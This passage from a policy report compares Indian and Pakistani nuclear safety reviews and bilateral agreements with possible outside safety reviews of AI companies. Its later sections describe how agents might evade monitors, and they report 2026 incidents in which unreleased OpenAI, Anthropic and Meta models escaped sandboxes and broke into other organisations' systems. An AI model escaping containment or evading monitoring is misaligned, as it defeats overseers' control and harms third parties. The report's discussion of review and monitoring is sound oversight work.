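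G. Nageshwar Rao, NPCIL's director of operations, hoped that the IAEA's endorsement would quieten the opposition. He told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that "here onwards people should not have apprehensions about Indian atomic reactors". NDTV reported that the reactors were among the best in the world and quoted the IAEA's head of operational safety as saying that India had "a high global safety rank". OSART teams do not rank plants, so these claims went well beyond what their method could support.

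The broadcaster also reported that A. Gopalakrishnan, the former regulator who wanted the IAEA to inspect Tarapur's oldest reactors, had objected. Rao replied that the agency could review them later if the government wished. The agency had not reviewed them by May 2022.

The protests at Kudankulam continued into 2013. In May, India's Supreme Court allowed the plant to open, subject to 15 directions on safety and related matters, and the first reactor started up in July. The movement then weakened, but the court's decision, the criminal cases and the sight of a working reactor explain this better than the IAEA mission does. The mission did not end the protests, though it may have reassured some villagers. Nobody seems to have surveyed them about it.

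Foreign engineers who had not seen Kudankulam were unlikely to reassure the villagers there. The reviewers had gone to the other end of the country to watch experienced staff run a small heavy-water plant of Indian design, while the villagers were worried about a new Russian reactor, a tsunami, the quality of imported parts, and warm water from the plant driving away fish. The government had already sent A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a former president and popular Tamil scientist, to Kudankulam in November 2011. He declared the plant safe, but the protests continued.

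Some of Kudankulam's opponents had asked for the plant's safety analysis and site evaluation. In April 2012 India's Central Information Commission, which decides disputes over access to official documents, ordered NPCIL to release them, but NPCIL challenged the order in court. Its refusal to publish the safety analysis damaged its case for trusting foreign reviewers. Without the documents, local people could not check whether the reviewers' praise for Rajasthan applied to the reactor near their homes.

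At Jaitapur, on the west coast, NPCIL planned to build six large French reactors. Police shot dead a protester there in April 2011. In early 2013 the state government greatly increased its compensation for land, and many owners accepted. The money probably did more to reduce the opposition than anything the IAEA wrote about Rajasthan, though some farmers and fishermen were still protesting in 2018. NPCIL had not started building the reactors by 2025, largely because it and the French had not agreed on price and liability.

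An operational review could not have settled the argument at Jaitapur, because the plant had not been built and no reactor of the proposed French design was operating anywhere in 2012. Reviewing maintenance would also not address the objections of a farmer who does not want to sell land or who doubts that anyone could evacuate the district.

In Pakistan, a favourable review did not prevent a similar dispute. In October 2014, five months after foreign regulators had finished reviewing PNRA, the Sindh High Court temporarily halted work on the two new Karachi reactors after residents complained that the authorities had approved the environmental assessment without a public hearing. The residents got a new assessment and a hearing, but only after the court intervened.

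### Have Indians and Pakistanis reviewed each other's plants?

India's NPCIL and Pakistan's PAEC both belong to WANO's regional centre in Tokyo, which organises reviews among its members. Yet there is no public record of an engineer from either country reviewing a power station in the other.

Indian and Pakistani experts have probably never reviewed each other's nuclear plants. The IAEA named the countries that supplied reviewers for Chashma in Pakistan in 2004 and 2015, and for Rajasthan in India in 2012. India was not on the lists for Chashma, and Pakistan was not on the list for Rajasthan. WANO does not publish its teams, so an exchange could have gone unreported, but a government that regarded the reviewers' country as its main enemy would have had to grant them visas to visit a nuclear site.

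This was a loss for safety, at least while Pakistan's first power reactor, at Karachi, was operating. Few people knew more than the Indian engineers at Rajasthan about keeping a Canadian reactor of that kind running without Canadian help.

Indian and Pakistani regulators meet at international gatherings. These meetings are useful, but participants learn only what their colleagues choose to describe.

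### The agreements of 1988 and 2007

India and Pakistan have dealt with the nuclear danger between them mainly through direct agreements. On 31 December 1988 they signed a pact not to attack each other's nuclear installations. According to the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time*, by a Pakistani and an Indian scholar, Pakistan's interest began with Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Pakistan feared India might do the same to its enrichment plant at Kahuta. India worried about the F-16 fighters the United States was selling to Pakistan.

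In 1985 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi reportedly proposed the pact to Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq. Gandhi also invited Zia to the opening of an Indian nuclear reactor. A huge Indian military exercise in 1986 and 1987 revived Pakistan's fears of an attack, which may have given both sides more reason to sign.

The pact has only three articles. Each country promises not to damage the other's nuclear installations or to help anyone else do so. On 1 January each year, it tells the other the latitude and longitude of its installations. The third article deals with ratification. The pact took effect in January 1991, and the two governments exchanged their first lists a year later.

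The pact covers enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as power stations, so it applies to places that no safety reviewer may enter. It requires much less disclosure than a review. India learns where a Pakistani plant is, but not whether its pumps work. Neither country may inspect the other's sites to check its list, and both keep the lists secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are complete. NDTV's *Explained* describes them as lists of civilian facilities, which is narrower than the pact requires. If that is right, one or both governments may be leaving out some of their most sensitive sites.

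The Stanley Center paper warns against proposals to expand the pact to cover dams or information about terrorist threats. It argues that the pact has lasted partly because it requires so little. The worry is reasonable, since the two governments agree on few other things. A longer list of protected places would also be of little use if they could not agree on how to exchange it.

The 2007 agreement requires India and Pakistan to tell each other immediately about any accident involving nuclear weapons that could spread radioactive material across the border or start a nuclear war. It does not cover ordinary reactor accidents, for which both countries rely on a 1986 international convention on early notification. They extended the agreement for five years in 2012 and again in 2017. It is unclear whether they renewed it when that term ended in 2022.

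In March 2022, India mistakenly fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan during maintenance, and publicly admitted it only two days later, after Pakistan had complained. The 2007 agreement did not apply because the missile carried no nuclear warhead, though the people tracking it on Pakistani radar could not have known that.

### The conflict of May 2025

After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April 2025, India blamed Pakistan and attacked targets there on 7 May. The two countries fought with missiles, drones and aircraft until a ceasefire on 10 May. According to NDTV, neither targeted the other's nuclear installations.

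The pact may have helped restrain both sides, since it gave them a clear rule and the coordinates they needed to follow it. But they had other good reasons for restraint. Radioactive material could have blown back across the border, and an attack on a nuclear site might have provoked a nuclear reply. In the war of December 1971, 17 years before the pact, India attacked Karachi's harbour and oil tanks, but there was no reported attack on the new reactor nearby. The safety reviews probably had even less influence than the pact, because the danger of bombing a reactor was obvious without an OSART report.

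On the last day of fighting, India struck a Pakistani air base at Sargodha, close to the Kirana Hills. Pakistani scientists had tested bomb designs in the hills in the 1980s without setting off a nuclear explosion, and outside analysts suspect that tunnels there now hold weapons. Social media users claimed that India had hit the site and caused a radiation leak, citing foreign aircraft supposedly sent to measure or contain it. On 12 May, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, denied that India had struck the hills and thanked a journalist for telling him that they contained a nuclear installation.

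A few days later, the IAEA told journalists that, based on the information available to it, no radiation leak or release had occurred at any nuclear facility in Pakistan. The agency had no inspectors in the Kirana Hills, but its statement is still good evidence against a large release, which monitoring stations in neighbouring countries would probably have detected. India had strong reason to publish such a reading and did not. A small spill of plutonium or uranium inside a tunnel would be much harder to detect from outside, but nobody has produced credible evidence of one.

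On 15 May Rajnath Singh, India's defence minister, told soldiers in Srinagar that the IAEA should supervise Pakistan's nuclear weapons. He asked whether the weapons were safe in the hands of an "irresponsible and rogue nation". Pakistan's foreign ministry replied that Singh did not understand the agency's responsibilities. It said the world should worry instead about repeated thefts of radioactive material in India, and called for an investigation.

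Pakistan was right that the IAEA does not supervise any country's nuclear arsenal, and India would not have accepted such supervision of its own. Singh's remark is better understood as wartime rhetoric than as a proposal. It did not lead to Pakistan's 2026 security mission, since Pakistan had held the preparatory workshop eight months before he spoke.

By then, foreign experts had been visiting both countries' power stations for decades. Neither Singh nor Pakistan's foreign ministry drew on their findings, most of which would have been irrelevant to a quarrel about weapons and stolen material. Despite the politicians' language, the older arrangement survived the conflict, and on 1 January 2026 Indian and Pakistani diplomats exchanged their lists of nuclear installations for the 35th year in a row.

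## Could AI developers open their safety practice while keeping capabilities secret?

India and Pakistan let foreign engineers criticise how they run their nuclear power stations without disclosing how many warheads they have. A company or state developing artificial intelligence (AI) could similarly invite outsiders to examine how it tests and monitors its models and contains them when they misbehave. It would keep its training methods and military uses of AI secret. It would also withhold its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

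### Proposals for rival states and for companies

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), considers what countries such as the United States and China could safely share and identifies four dangers. Joint safety research could make everyone's models more capable, including in harmful ways. It could help the country that is behind to catch up. It could expose secrets about other technologies; for example, studying how AI might attack a power grid reveals where the grid is weak. It could also let a rival hide a back door in software that both sides use.

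Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research and judge protocols and verification to be easier for rivals to cooperate on. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as rules for reporting incidents, and they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification means checking a claim a developer has made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. Rivals would find it harder to share infrastructure, such as computing centres, or to work together on evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. An OSART-style review would mostly compare a developer's practice with protocols, so it would be easier for rivals to cooperate on until the reviewers ask for test results.

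The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from setting off a warhead. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that sharing more complex safety technology requires closer technical contact and much more trust. That is discouraging for AI developers, because their monitoring software is complex and closely tied to their other internal systems.

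Government institutes have already tested AI models together. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested o1, a model from the American company OpenAI, before its release. A wider network of institutes also ran a pilot exercise with testing software that two members had developed. But these governments were on good terms, so the exercises are weak evidence about what rivals would accept.

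*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that it may be too early for arms control in AI, partly because the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. It recommends considering confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting what anyone may build. A safety review by invitation would be one such measure.

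Other proposals concern companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that auditors review developers' risk assessments, emergency procedures and safety culture, and cites the IAEA's site visits as a model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) concerns outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies, and its references include an account of a WANO peer review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties assess safety and security practices at the leading companies.

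### Six review areas at an AI company

Six of the areas that an OSART team covers have fairly clear counterparts at an AI company. Much of a review there would concern agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. Developers increasingly use their best agents to write code, run experiments and monitor other models.

| OSART area | Counterpart at an AI company | What it would reveal about capabilities |
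|---|---|---|
| Leadership and management | Who can delay a release or stop a training run, and whether the board hears bad news | Little, apart from release plans |
| Training and qualification | How staff learn to run dangerous tests, grant permissions to agents and respond to alarms | Almost nothing |
| Operations | What agents may do, who watches them, and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm | Potentially a lot, because work logs show what the agents can do unaided |
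| Maintenance | Repairing test environments, cancelling old permissions, and rechecking monitors after each change of model | Some, because the schedule shows how often models change |
| Operating experience | Reports of incidents and near misses, their causes, and whether anyone fixed them | Some, because a report may describe what the model managed to do |
| Emergency preparedness | Who can shut a model down, how quickly, and whom the company warns | Little, but an attacker could use the details |

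To assess management, a reviewer could ask about the last five times the safety staff wanted to delay a release, and what happened each time. The answers would show whether those staff have real influence. They would also reveal some release dates, but those dates lose their value as secrets within months.

Operations would need more care. Suppose the reviewers have agents attempt 40 harmless actions that the company's rules forbid, such as opening a file unrelated to the task. The monitor flags 34 of them, and staff read 20 of those alarms within an hour. The reviewers can then tell that half of the forbidden actions reached a person in time and that 14 alarms went unread during that hour, without needing to know what the agents were working on.

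The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite, limited observation in a similar way. It let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. In the AI example, the reviewers get counts of alarms but not the agents' logs.

But the exercise only tests whether the monitor detects clumsy misbehaviour. A more capable agent might disguise what it was doing. To test for that, the reviewers would have to let the company's best agent try to evade the monitor, and the result would show how good the agent was at evasion. The company could keep that secret by using an older agent, but the reviewers would then learn much less about the risk.

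### What incident reports give away

In July 2026, during an internal test, several of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running software. They evaded the company's monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later published an account of the incident, and it has also described other cases of its agents misbehaving.

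The account revealed that the models could break into another company's systems without anyone asking them to, a capability that a rival would want to know about. OpenAI had little chance of keeping this secret, since there was a victim. It also disclosed that it had temporarily slowed its model development and had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, disclosed three cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In August the press reported a similar break-in by a model from Meta. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) attributes the incidents at both companies to misconfigured test environments that let the models reach the internet.

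Nuclear operators share this kind of lesson through WANO. An engineer at a third company needs to know that a supposedly closed test environment may have an open connection, and how to check for one. A two-sentence warning can explain this without giving the model's name, its test scores or the method it used to break in. Developers could exchange such reports routinely, just as NPCIL sends WANO several dozen a year.

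Failures that depend on what the model can do would be harder to report. If a model escaped through an unknown flaw it had found in widely used software, a useful report would have to mention the flaw, and any reader would learn that the model could find such flaws. The developer could repair the software before publishing the report. It could also report only the weakness in its own safeguards, but other developers might then underestimate how strong theirs needed to be.

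### One model with civil and military uses

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on the issue that matters most to a government, keeping its military capabilities secret. A power reactor and a bomb are separate objects, so India and Pakistan could let reviewers into their reactors while hiding their weapons. But an AI model that helps a bank find and fix flaws in its software can also find flaws for an army to exploit. Hatz reports that many critics of the nuclear analogy argue similarly that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment.

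A government could still run the military version of a model on its own guarded computers and let reviewers see only the commercial operation. This would protect plans, targets and battlefield data, but it would not hide what the model can do. A reviewer who learned that the commercial version could find serious flaws in common software could safely assume that the military version could too. By contrast, a visitor who learns how much electricity a reactor produces learns much less about the country's bombs.

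AI developers have already given up much of the secrecy around their models' capabilities. They sell access to released models, so a rival government can buy an account and run its own tests, and some developers publish the weights. A review of how a company supervises a released model would therefore reveal little about its capabilities that a determined rival had not already measured.

Unreleased models are harder to open to safety review. Companies use their most capable models internally first, often with broad permissions, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal ones. Safety reviewers would most want to examine these models, but spies would too. The nearest nuclear equivalent might be Dhruva, an Indian plutonium-producing reactor that is closed to outsiders.

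AI reviews would also have a different kind of host. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and request OSART missions, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. An American company might be willing to admit a foreign reviewer whom the American government would bar. The company might also object for its own reasons. WANO works partly because operators in India and Canada seldom compete for customers. AI companies sell much the same product worldwide, so employees of one would be an awkward choice to review another.

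### When a safety test measures capability

Reviewers can check a cooling pump without learning how to build a bomb, but many AI safety tests directly measure what a model can do. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers try to get that help from it, so the score is both a safety finding and a military secret.

A safety test's method can be as sensitive as its score. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to improve its performance. In a mild example from Bucknall and colleagues, telling a language model to think step by step noticeably improved its results, and some developers later built that instruction into their models. A rival that learned better techniques could use them to improve its own models. A good test of a dangerous skill would also help someone trying to create that skill, because it would show whether each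 attempt had worked.

One reply is to review the procedures and leave out the scores. Reviewers could ask whether the company tested the model before using it internally, whether the testers had enough time, who received the results, and whether anybody acted on them. They would probably fail a company that skipped or ignored its tests. But they would pass a company that conscientiously ran a bad test, because they can't judge a test's quality if they aren't allowed to see the questions or the results.

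Another reply is to conduct the test so that neither side learns more than it must. The reviewers could run a sealed set of questions on the company's model, using a machine with no outside connection. The company would not see the questions, and the machine would report only whether the score was above an agreed limit, without showing the reviewers the answers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early experiments suggest that such an arrangement can at least keep the test questions private.

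Even a yes-or-no answer reveals information. If the limit marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, a rival government learns what it most wants to know from a "yes". Repeated tests reveal more, especially if reviewers can choose a new limit each time. They would then need only seven answers to find a score between 0 and 100 to the nearest point, because each answer halves the range. An agreement would therefore have to fix the limits and the number of tests in advance.

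The reviewers would also have to know that the company had given them the right model. A host could submit a weaker one, much as a government can send an OSART team to one of its better plants. Researchers are working on verification methods that would confirm, for example, whether a developer trained a particular model on a particular set of data. Rivals could develop these methods together, which would give both sides more reason to trust them. One side might secretly build in a way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

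Some safety tests reveal much less. Evaluating a company's systems for monitoring and controlling its models does not seem to carry the same risks as evaluating the models themselves. Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers does not seem to carry them either. Rivals could start with these tests, although they address some of the less frightening problems.

### Reviewing without agreed standards

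OSART reviewers measure a plant against the IAEA safety standards, but AI has no equivalent standards that rival states accept. If a reviewer said a company was giving its agents too much freedom, the company could reply that this was just an opinion.

There are partial substitutes. Many developers have written safety frameworks, which describe the risks they will test for and what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Several leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese government think-tank. The European Union's code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators. An Illinois law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

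Checking a company against its own framework is worthwhile because it shows whether the company keeps its promises, but it also rewards a company for promising little. A nuclear operator whose fire doors are in bad condition, by contrast, cannot lower the IAEA's standard for them.

WANO takes another approach and compares plants with the best in the industry. AI reviewers could likewise tell a company that it takes a day to read its alarms while a competitor takes ten minutes. They would first need to have seen many companies, and so far outside evaluators have worked inside very few. By contrast, commercial reactors had been running for more than twenty years when the IAEA started OSART missions in 1982.

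Governments might also disagree about which risks deserve a standard. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal for four new institutions, lists this among the main criticisms of an IAEA for AI. It replies that governments already agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that independent tests can supply evidence where they disagree. This is a fair reply about the size of the danger, but it is less helpful on what a company should do about it, which a safety standard has to specify.

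Speed is also a problem. An OSART mission takes about three years from the first request to the follow-up visit, and an AI company may replace its main model several times in that period. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators work in companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Any standard would have to describe results, such as how quickly someone must be able to stop an agent, because rules about particular software would soon be outdated.

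### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American companies have already let reviewers in. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, including one that could have made the monitoring miss some of the agents' activity. That weakness would have been very hard to find without detailed knowledge of the company's internal systems, which is a good reason to let reviewers inside.

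After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. By comparison, an OSART team has about three weeks for a single power station. METR and Redwood could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They asked for a fuller set of records than OpenAI had first provided, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

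These visits show that a reviewer can find serious faults in an AI company and publish conclusions without revealing its secrets. They are poor evidence about rivals, because the reviewers and the companies came from the same country and shared some concerns.

Anthropic then went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar commitment on access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November.

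Letting evaluators examine training is closer to the access that India's own regulator had to the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre before 2000 than to the bargain that India and Pakistan made with the IAEA. The evaluators will see some of the company's most valuable secrets, so the company has to trust them not to repeat what they learn. A company can do this with people it has vetted, but it is hard to imagine Anthropic giving the same access to a team from Beijing.

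Charnock and colleagues suggest ways to limit the leaks:

- Evaluators use the company's computers and work in a secure room, away from unrelated projects.
- The company records what they open and checks what they take away.
- They wait for a period before they can take a job with a competitor.

Banks and nuclear inspectors already work under rules like these. A senior American bank examiner may have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. With a strict enough waiting period, an evaluator could pose less of this risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor at once.

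The paper also sensibly proposes letting the company remove sensitive details from the public reports, while the evaluators keep control of the text and state whether the missing material affected their conclusions. Readers would at least know if something important had been left out.

Voluntary reviews are weak because the most careless company can decline them. It may even gain by declining, since admitting evaluators creates records that a court could later demand. In late September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it was also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had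 already questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race it proposed to slow down.

Three members of Congress want to make some outside checks compulsory. In November they published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. One sponsor, Celeste Maloy, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

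Anthropic had circulated a draft bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The host of an OSART mission normally pays too, but the IAEA chooses the team. If an AI company could choose its evaluators, it could hire more lenient ones the next year. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected more broadly that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

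### The American and Chinese incident channel

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. These steps are much more modest than a review. Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The next round of talks was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

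A channel like this resembles India and Pakistan's 2007 agreement on nuclear weapons accidents, which involves no visits and lets each side decide what to report. That agreement did not cover India's stray missile in 2022, and the United States and China could have the same problem unless they agree on what counts as an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues recommended working on a common definition and on who should receive which details.

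Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers. A quick message from Beijing could persuade Washington that it was an accident and not an attack. But Beijing would have to admit that a Chinese model was capable of the break-in, and Washington would have to believe an explanation it could not check. If outside reviewers had examined how the company contained its models, they could at least say whether such an accident was plausible.

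Those reviewers would probably have to come from a third country, like the OSART teams that India and Pakistan accepted. Singapore, which developed some of the software for the joint tests by government institutes, might be acceptable to both the US and Chinese governments. But very few organisations are qualified to review a leading AI company, and the two that worked at OpenAI in 2026 are both American.
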